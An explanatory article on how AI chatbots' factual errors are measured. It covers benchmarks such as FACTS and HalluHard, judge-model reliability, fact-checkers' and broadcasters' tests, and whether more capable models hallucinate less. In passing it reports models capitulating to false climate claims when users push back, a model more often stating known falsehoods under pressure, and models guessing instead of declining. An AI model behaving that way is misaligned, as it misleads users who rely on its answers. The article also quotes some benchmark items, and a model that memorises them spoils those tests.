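Real errors aren't independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name may get their birthplaces, jobs and awards all wrong. If errors always came in groups of five, the same 2% error rate would leave about 82% of 50-claim answers free of error instead of 36%. The true figure for most models is probably in between, so an evaluator should count the error-free answers directly instead of estimating their number from the average error rate.

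Precision and the share of error-free answers are both reasonable measures, but they suit different uses. Precision suits an editor who will check every sentence anyway and mostly wants to know how many corrections to expect. Someone who plans to forward a report unread needs all of it to be right, so the share of error-free answers is more useful to them.

### The FACTS suite

Google DeepMind released the FACTS suite in December 2025 with Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts AI competitions and benchmarks. Three of the suite's four parts were new, and the fourth, Grounding, already existed. Kaggle runs all the tests and keeps some of the questions private to limit contamination. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how each part works.

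| Part | Task | What an accurate response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Answer a request using only a supplied document | Every claim agrees with the document, and the response properly addresses the request |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | It covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing known |
| Parametric | Answer a short factual question from memory | It matches the reference answer |
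| Search | Answer a harder question using a search tool | It matches the reference answer |

Only Grounding and Multimodal grade whole responses. Grounding gives no credit to a response with even one unsupported claim, so it roughly measures the share of error-free answers, but it checks claims against a document rather than against facts about the world. The documents can be up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many requests are for summaries or explanations.

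In Multimodal, people write a list of facts about each image and label some of them essential. One image shows a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with "H" and "I" in yellow so that they spell "HI". A model covered all four essential facts but described the artist's name as white when it was black, so its response failed. Labelling facts as essential helps to discourage padding, because other details earn no credit and a wrong one can make the response fail.

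Parametric has 2,104 questions based on what many users ask about, all with answers in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer correctly. Search has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine, so no model scores higher just because its developer has a better one.

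The combined FACTS score is the average accuracy on the four parts. These are some of the results from December 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
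| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |

The combined score hides large differences between the parts of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are less than a point apart overall, but Claude is 26 points ahead on Grounding, and o3 is 26 points ahead on Parametric. A company that wants a model to summarise contracts would do much better with Claude. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro overall entirely because of the short-answer parts, since the newer model did worse on Grounding and about the same on Multimodal.

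FACTS tests factual correctness, but its score gives no credit for declining to answer. On Parametric, o3 beat GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7% in the detailed results, but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave about one more right answer and ten more wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues report the share of attempted answers that were right as a secondary measure.

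By March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with 67.7%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. Gemini 3 Pro's score in the paper was higher, at 68.8%, so its score on the live leaderboard must have been lower, and the two published figures aren't directly comparable. Even the best models at that point failed about a third of the time on average, on questions selected partly for their difficulty.

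### HalluHard and its citations

HalluHard tests models in conversations about areas where mistakes can have serious consequences. It has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers a seed question, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers. The prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

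For law, research and medicine, the judge checks whether each cited source exists and supports what the model wrote. A claim fails if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its builders had chosen facts that don't change. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

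Checking every claim would be expensive, so Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of these three subjects and sampled five claims from each answer. That gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so a judge instead checks them for nonexistent packages, made-up functions and similar errors, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

The table gives the share of claims that failed in the first three subjects and the share of answers that failed in coding.

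| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The introduction to the *HalluHard* paper gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, but that figure is right only for Opus. The averages are also a little odd because they mix claims with whole answers.

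Search helped a great deal in research and medicine. It made little difference for GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in coding, where the rates rose by amounts small enough to be due to chance. These models date from late 2025, so the figures may not apply to the newest ones.

HalluHard mostly measures whether claims are grounded in cited sources, not whether they are true, so a failure rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. A model without search has to cite papers from memory, and a true statement fails if its citation has the wrong year or page number. A claim also fails if the source only partly supports it. This standard is reasonable for a lawyer preparing a court filing, who needs the citation to be right, but too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true.

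Search reduced bad references more than it reduced claims that a real source didn't support. In research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference, meaning one the model had invented or misdescribed, fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The judge automatically fails the content of any claim with a bad reference, so subtracting those claims from the content failures leaves the ones with a real source that didn't support them. These fell from about 45% of all claims to 23% for Opus but stayed at about 45% for GPT-5.2.

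Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the difference. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs it couldn't open from the search results. If so, part of Opus's advantage came from using easier sources. A model that cites an encyclopedia for everything might score well here and still be less useful to a researcher.

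Failures became more common later in a conversation, except in coding, where they became less common. A model's input includes its earlier answers, so it can treat its own mistake as an established fact. In research conversations, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Coding failures probably declined because the conversations began with a broad request and narrowed to a small fix, which left the model less to invent.

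In a separate test with 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain on questions about invented papers or artworks than on questions about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model's training data usually contains some trace of an obscure paper, which makes the model more likely to guess, but nothing about an invented one. Tests that use only invented items could therefore overstate how often a model abstains instead of guessing.

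### Gaps in the evidence

An "unsupported" mark means only that the judge didn't find support for the claim. Wikipedia might not mention that a minor politician once taught chemistry, so FActScore would count that claim against the model even if it's true. Such tests mark more true claims as unsupported when the subject is obscure. Models also make more mistakes on obscure subjects, and the score doesn't separate those mistakes from true claims that the source omits.

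Searching the whole web fills many of these gaps but creates others. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini models with search because their judge couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned. Paywalls and broken pages can also stop a judge from reading a source. Under HalluHard's rules for legal claims, a technical failure to open a page doesn't count as a hallucination, which is fair to the model but leaves some false claims unchecked.

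The web also contains mistakes. If a popular website wrongly gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków, a search may find that page, and the judge may then mark the same mistake in a model's answer as supported.

One alternative uses no outside sources. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (*Is This Your Final Answer?*, 2026) test whether a model's answer stays the same when they add a harmless sentence before the question. For example, they write that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They repeat this many times and measure how much the answers change.

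Stable answers were more often factual. On FActScore's biographies, this method scored 0.873 at separating factual output from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating the same question without the extra sentence scored 0.858, so most of the benefit comes from asking more than once. Asking a model how confident it was scored 0.496, no better than chance. But a model that consistently credits Curie with discovering penicillin would also pass, so stability is more useful for deciding which claims to check first than for replacing the check.

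### When the judge is wrong

Judge models also make mistakes, and the best way to measure these is to have people grade the same responses. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten answers to research questions. Checking about 120 claims took them about ten hours because they first had to understand the cited papers. The students agreed with each other on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. *HalluHard*'s automatic judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

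That six-point advantage over SAFE amounts to about seven claims, so it's weak evidence by itself. But it has a plausible explanation, since SAFE hadn't seen enough of the source in half of the cases where only the new judge was right. A separate check of 100 legal claims gave a similar result. A person agreed with the judge on 86% of the verdicts about content.

Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be. The judge rejected one reference because the citation ended at page 644 and the article ran to page 645, but the human checker accepted it. The judge was too lenient with an answer about a trademark case, accepting a general rule about puns in brand names that the court had never stated. The human checker rejected that rule.

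The judges for FACTS Grounding did worse. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, which gives the following error counts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses that it rejected | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Ungrounded responses that it accepted | 35 of 68 | 22 of 68 |
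| Correct verdicts overall | 76% | 72% |

A judge that approved every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model, but it would never have caught an error. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose judges using a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half of the ungrounded ones.

Some of these mistakes cancel out in a model's total. On average, the two judges passed 70% of the responses, while people passed 79%. But the mistakes also make the differences between models look smaller. If the judges made errors at these rates for every model, a real gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 4. The leaderboard's margin of error of about 2 points accounts for the sampling of questions but not for mistakes like these.

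Judge errors matter more as models improve. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a model with no errors would appear to get 5% of its claims wrong. A measured error rate of 1%, like the LongFact figure for GPT-5, is believable only if the judge almost never rejects a true claim. That's plausible for well-documented facts but not for the research papers in HalluHard.

Using several judges helps counter models' tendency to favour their own output. FACTS Grounding averages the verdicts of a Google model and an OpenAI model for this reason. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues tried a panel of judges from Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that it ranked the models in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so they kept the single judge. That result is some evidence against favouritism in marking short answers, where the judge only compares a response with a reference answer, but it doesn't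 show that judges are unbiased when they mark long ones. A panel also can't correct a mistake that all its members make, such as marking a popular myth as true.

Human audits can catch shared mistakes, but people make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with earlier human verdicts on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged that SAFE was right in 76. The human checkers had been limited to Wikipedia, which probably explains many of their errors. An audit is most convincing when the people have at least as much evidence as the machine, as the students did in the *HalluHard* study.

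Checking a claim by hand takes about five minutes, so auditing a whole leaderboard this way is impractical. A few hundred randomly chosen claims would be enough to estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects a claim, and the evaluator could then use those error rates to correct the published scores. The sample should include answers from every leading model, because a model's writing style may affect how often the judge rejects its claims.

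### True claims in a misleading answer

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets, and the model replies that the painkiller is sold without a prescription, that millions of people use it and that it works within half an hour. All three claims are true, so the answer has a precision of 100%. But if the painkiller stops the tablets from working properly, the answer has left out the fact the person needed.

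F1-at-K wouldn't reliably detect this, because it counts supported claims regardless of their importance. Adding seven more true sentences about the painkiller's history would give the answer full marks at K = 10.

FACTS Grounding has a partial safeguard: its judges disqualify vague responses, such as one that explained a fall in a company's revenue only by saying "The company faced challenges in Q3". The painkiller answer is specific and on topic, so a judge might still accept it.

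The list of essential facts in FACTS Multimodal is a better solution. If "this painkiller can interfere with blood-pressure tablets" is on the list, an answer without it fails, however many other true things it contains. But someone who knows the subject has to write a list for every question, and the judge has to apply it correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that their judge's scores for how many essential facts a response covered correlated only moderately (0.64) with human raters' scores.

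## Testing chatbots on current facts in everyday use

Short-answer tests such as SimpleQA leave out facts that change, but people often ask chatbots about such facts, for example how much a benefit pays or when voter registration closes. Testing the answers requires keeping the answer key current and asking the same questions more than once. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups have started doing this, mostly with chatbots that can search the web.

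### What a fixed question set misses

Web search doesn't guarantee a current answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports outdated answers from Microsoft's Copilot. When Dutch journalists asked Copilot in late May 2025 who the Pope was, it answered that it was Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. In another test, Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A judge model that only compared this claim with its source might have accepted it.

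Some questions also have different answers in different places. When the consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots on money questions, the answers depended on whether the question mentioned that the user was in the UK. Even mentioning the UK may not be specific enough, because some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A test with only one correct answer per question can't measure whether a chatbot warned the user that the rules vary by location.

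A chatbot's answers can change from day to day even when the facts don't. A model's output is partly random, its search results vary, and its developer may update it without notice. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random. A test on a single day has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a daily test over ten weeks has less than a 0.1% chance of missing it. Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, *Humanity's First Exam*, also repeats each question, but its correct answers don't depend on the date.

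### Full Fact's daily questions

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark built around these problems. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. Some were simple factual questions, while others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People then marked the responses against five criteria.

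TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of their mistakes. The table lists one result for each criterion.

| Criterion | What a good response does | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Makes accurate claims and represents the evidence correctly | Gemini gave a wrong total for migrants arriving in small boats |
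| Transparency | Cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion | Models were inconsistent about crediting claims to sources |
| Timeliness | Gives current information and recognises when it may be out of date | On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July |
| Consistency | Gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings | Several models dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and 2022 on others |
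| Civic responsibility | Treats democratic questions in a balanced way and doesn't amplify misinformation | No model repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions |

Full Fact found that the models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately. They also resisted misinformation, which is encouraging because the contested questions gave them several chances to repeat popular false claims.

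The failures often involved rules or figures that had changed. Several chatbots said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. TRT Haber reports that Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old rate as current. Several models also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

The football question shows why consistency and timeliness need separate marks. England's women won the European Championship in both 2022 and 2025, so "2022" used to be the right answer. A chatbot that still gave it every day would be consistent but wrong. However, a chatbot that changed its answer about the prime minister in July was right to do so. Annotators therefore have to know when a fact changed before they can count a different answer as a fault.

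A chatbot can also change its answer within one conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a University College London study for UNESCO. Models got about 90% of straightforward climate questions right, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. Asking each question once a day in a new conversation would not reveal this drop.

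### A correct subtraction with a false result

One of Full Fact's questions asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most models gave correct figures. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210, and the fact-checkers worked out how it had got there:

1. It took the total for the year so far, 14,526, which ran up to and including 1 August.
2. It took the figure for July, 2,316.
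3. It subtracted one from the other: 14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210.

The arithmetic is right, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August, which Gemini also needed to subtract to get the total for January to June.

An automatic test with a current answer key could have marked 12,210 wrong, but it wouldn't have explained the mistake. If the test allowed a small margin of error for numbers, it might have accepted the answer. A program that checked each claim separately could have confirmed both starting figures and the subtraction. The fact-checkers noticed that the dates didn't match, which suggests that the chatbot should look for the official half-year figure before trying to calculate one.

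The error matters little to someone who wants a rough idea of the number, but more to a journalist who prints 12,210 as the official total. The tone of the answers would not have warned either of them. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether their information was right, outdated or about something that hadn't happened yet.

### Journalists mark 2,709 news answers

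The study by the EBU and the BBC was much broader, but it tested chatbots at a single point in time. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters chose 30 core questions based on their audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

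Journalists then rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked each response's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact, gave enough context, or added opinions that weren't in the source. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
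|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes responses with significant sourcing or context problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20% of responses, with the four assistants ranging from 18% to 22%. Missing context was a significant problem in 14%. Gemini's poor overall result came mostly from its sourcing, and without Gemini the 45% would fall to about 34%.

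Bad sourcing still matters, because a reader can't easily check a claim if the link doesn't lead to its source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as evidence and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this information. An automatic judge could have caught the wrong link. But if Gemini had linked to the programme itself, the judge might have accepted the claim because the words matched the source, whereas a French journalist knew the programme was a comedy.

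Results varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept rising after the earthquake, so articles from different days gave different numbers, and an assistant could easily find an outdated one.

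In the BBC's part of the new study, 37% of responses had a significant issue, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study that used answers from December 2024. The earlier round had 362 responses and the new one had 237. If the responses are treated as random samples, that drop is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The rounds also differed in two ways that would bias the comparison in opposite directions. The earlier round used paid versions of several assistants, which should have improved its results, while the new one probably asked about fewer fast-moving stories, because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions earlier.

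Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own material, for example by starting a question with "Use NPR sources where possible." Most users wouldn't do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since chatbots may take readers away from their websites. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but a journalist could still be strict with all four.

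According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis, which would show whether newer assistants handle changing stories better.

### False claims that are already circulating

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat specific false claims from the news. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures that the EBU study quotes.

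Assuming every remaining answer rejected the false claim, correct rejections also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones because they had stopped declining to answer. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement, even though the share of false answers among the questions they answered rose from about 26% to 35%, making their answers less reliable.

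Search can contribute to the problem by finding propaganda. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to a Russian network of false news sites. The linked sources may well have matched the claim, even though it was false.

By January 2026, the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In this round, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. The drop from 35% may not mean much, because ten claims are few and a new set drawn from the news may be easier or harder than the last. Readers must fill in a form to get the full report, which makes the method harder to scrutinise. The questions concern false claims about controversial topics, so neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary use.

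The timing of such a test also affects the result. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window wrongly described it as real. Some chatbots corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving incorrect information. A test run after the fact-checks appeared would have missed some of the errors that early readers had already seen.

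### Which product, whose judgement

A public chatbot combines a model with search, safety instructions and other features. Researchers often access the model through an API instead, which lets a program send many questions automatically. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a dispute over this difference. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in the US midterms were outdated or inaccurate in October 2026. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, it gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

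Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the study used the API. The researchers said they had compared the API with the website and found similar results. Their comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Testing the public product avoids this objection but is harder to automate and repeat.

Products also change during and after a test. The EBU study used ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o, but by 16 October 2025, five days before the study came out, the free version ran on GPT-5. In Full Fact's ten-week test, a chatbot's answers could change because of an update, a new search result or chance. Each would affect a user in the same way, but someone who wanted to know which model was best would need to tell them apart.

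Reported failure rates also depend on which kinds of fault the judges count. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had experts judge 12,542 responses from four chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a materially flawed answer about the midterms at 90%, but that figure includes political bias and poor choice of sources. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. That rate is still high, and it is less open to dispute because people disagree much more about what counts as political bias than about whether a date is wrong.

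These error rates don't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an experiment in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount on average. This average doesn't rule out serious individual errors, such as a missed deadline, but it suggests that chatbots can inform people about as well as search engines do.

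### The cost of human checking

Five chatbots answering 22 questions a day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 responses. At half an hour each, checking them all would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and journalists in the EBU study reported that a single response could take several hours. Such tests use few questions mainly because checking takes so long, but 22 questions about British life can't support a general ranking of chatbots, especially for users in other countries.

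Automation allows much larger tests. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,000 question-and-answer pairs about UK government, all generated from the official website, gov.uk. They cover far more rules than Full Fact could check by hand. But whenever a rule changes, someone has to update the answers that depend on it, and running a benchmark once can't show whether chatbots' answers stay current.

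Full Fact's method would take less human work if a program compared each day's answer with the previous day's and sent a person only the answers that changed. That would catch the switch between 2022 and 2025 in the football answers. It would miss a chatbot that gave the old £8.86 rate every day, so someone would still have to check a sample of the answers that stayed the same.

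## Whether stronger models make fewer factual errors

The number of factual errors a model makes depends on how much it knows and how well it declines questions it can't answer. There is good evidence that stronger models know more, but much weaker evidence that they are better at declining. Without separate factual tests, a buyer therefore can't assume that the model with the best reasoning and coding scores also makes the fewest factual errors.

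### Signs that capability helps

Model size has the clearest link to factual accuracy. Among open models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones generally answered more AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Models that cost more to run on the test also tended to have better net scores. Among other exceptions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 at its high setting, which costs much more to run.

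An older study, *Safetywashing* (2024) by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, found that a model's general capability largely predicted its score on a different test, TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. The researchers were testing whether benchmarks sold as safety tests, including TruthfulQA, measure anything beyond general capability. They combined each model's results on a range of standard benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it.

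That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose answer options contain clues that a more capable model is probably better at spotting. The same study found little correlation between capability and calibration error, so even in 2024, a strong model's confidence was not necessarily a reliable guide to whether its answer was correct.

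In the most recent evidence, from autumn 2026, the same two models led both Artificial Analysis's general index and its factual test. The general scores below come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and the net scores come from the AA-Omniscience v1.1 table.

| Model | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience net score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 |
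| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 46 or lower |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 46 |

The general index and the factual scores agree only near the top of the table. Fable 5.1 is eight points behind Astra on the general index, but Astra doesn't score higher on facts. Astra's lead on the general index is therefore not a good reason to prefer it for a job that depends on recall.

### A correlation that is partly built in

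The Intelligence Index has included the factual test AA-Omniscience since version 4.0. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it listed AA-Omniscience among the ten tests then in the index. Comparing the index with AA-Omniscience therefore partly compares the test with itself.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Take ten tests that have nothing to do with one another, with equally spread-out scores, and average them with equal weights. The covariance between any one test and the average is a tenth of that test's variance, and the average's standard deviation is 1/√10 of the test's. Dividing the first by the product of the two standard deviations gives

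correlation = (1/10) / (1/√10) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

So each test would correlate at about 0.32 with the average, even though no test predicts any other. The real index doesn't weight its parts equally, so its built-in correlation will differ from 0.32, but it won't be zero. Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 on the general index may also come partly from its six-point lead on the factual test.

Leaving the factual test out of the index before comparing the two fixes this problem. Jackson and colleagues published such a comparison in November 2025, when the index didn't yet include their benchmark. The index combined ten other tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and several coding tests. They concluded that a high score on the index did not reliably predict either strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate.

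Their examples go in both directions. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but badly on the factual test because they guessed so often. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model well behind the leaders on general tasks, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. These cases show that the general index can mislead a buyer about particular models, but the two scores could still be correlated across all 36 models. Jackson and colleagues don't give a correlation coefficient.

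A correlation with coding or reasoning scores alone would be more useful still, since most leaderboards measure those. Artificial Analysis plots net scores against the whole index, model size, cost and release date, but not against coding or reasoning separately, so the available evidence is individual cases. According to Tom's Hardware, Carbon trailed Opus 5.5 at programming but led on facts. GPT-5.5 is a more striking case because its coding results were so strong.

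### GPT-5.5: first in general, third on facts

GPT-5.5 took first place on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, three points ahead of the best models from Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that it also led Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line tasks, and set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. However, its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

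In the April table from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.5 came third on the net score with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Opus 4.7 with 26. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the table, 17%, but was not among the top models on the general index.

GPT-5.5 missed 43 of every 100 questions and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37. The table below shows the same calculation for its rivals and two earlier OpenAI models. The GPT-5.4 figures are approximate and come from Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate*. They are consistent with the 14-point rise in net score that Artificial Analysis reported between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

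| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 89% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |

In the three OpenAI rows, a stronger model made fewer errors. Wrong answers fell by about a quarter, from 49 to 37, and right answers rose by 18, even though the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%.

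All of that improvement came from greater knowledge. If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%, it would have given about 35 wrong answers instead of 37. The added knowledge therefore prevented about 14 errors, but guessing slightly more often when it lacked the answer added about two.

Opus 4.7 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the general index and got 11 fewer questions right, but it made only about half as many errors. A buyer who cared mostly about avoiding wrong answers would have done better with Opus, but could not have learned this from the general index or the accuracy figure.

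### Knowing more and declining more

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are the clearest pair for separating the effect of knowledge from that of caution. In the November 2025 results, both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, which comes to about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, while GPT-5 gave about 49. The two models knew about the same amount, but GPT-5 made ten more errors per 100 questions because it guessed more often.

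A model's size doesn't seem to determine how willing it is to guess. In the same results, larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with about nine billion parameters, had a better net score than some models its size or larger. Jackson and colleagues noted when they launched the benchmark that Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

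A new model can also answer more questions correctly than the one it replaces while guessing more often. OpenAI reported an early example in April 2025 in the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, using PersonQA, an internal set of questions about well-known people.

| PersonQA | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
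| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 was much better than o1 at maths and coding, and it also knew more about people. But its hallucination rate was twice as high. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. If both columns are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 declined or avoided 37% of them and o3 only 8%. Counting a wrong answer as minus one then gives o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26. o4-mini did worse still, but it is a smaller model, so one would expect it to know less.

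Anthropic reports that on factual questions answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false if the harm seems small. Larger models also tended to be less honest under pressure in the MASK study.

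There are also examples of stronger models doing better. According to hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, including how often it made up facts and how well it resisted questions with a false premise. It was Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

But the same digest describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core aims of that model's training. Anthropic was working on both capability and honesty, so their improving together doesn't show that one caused the other. Any comparison between old and new models has the same problem, because a newer model usually has both more capability and more training against hallucination.

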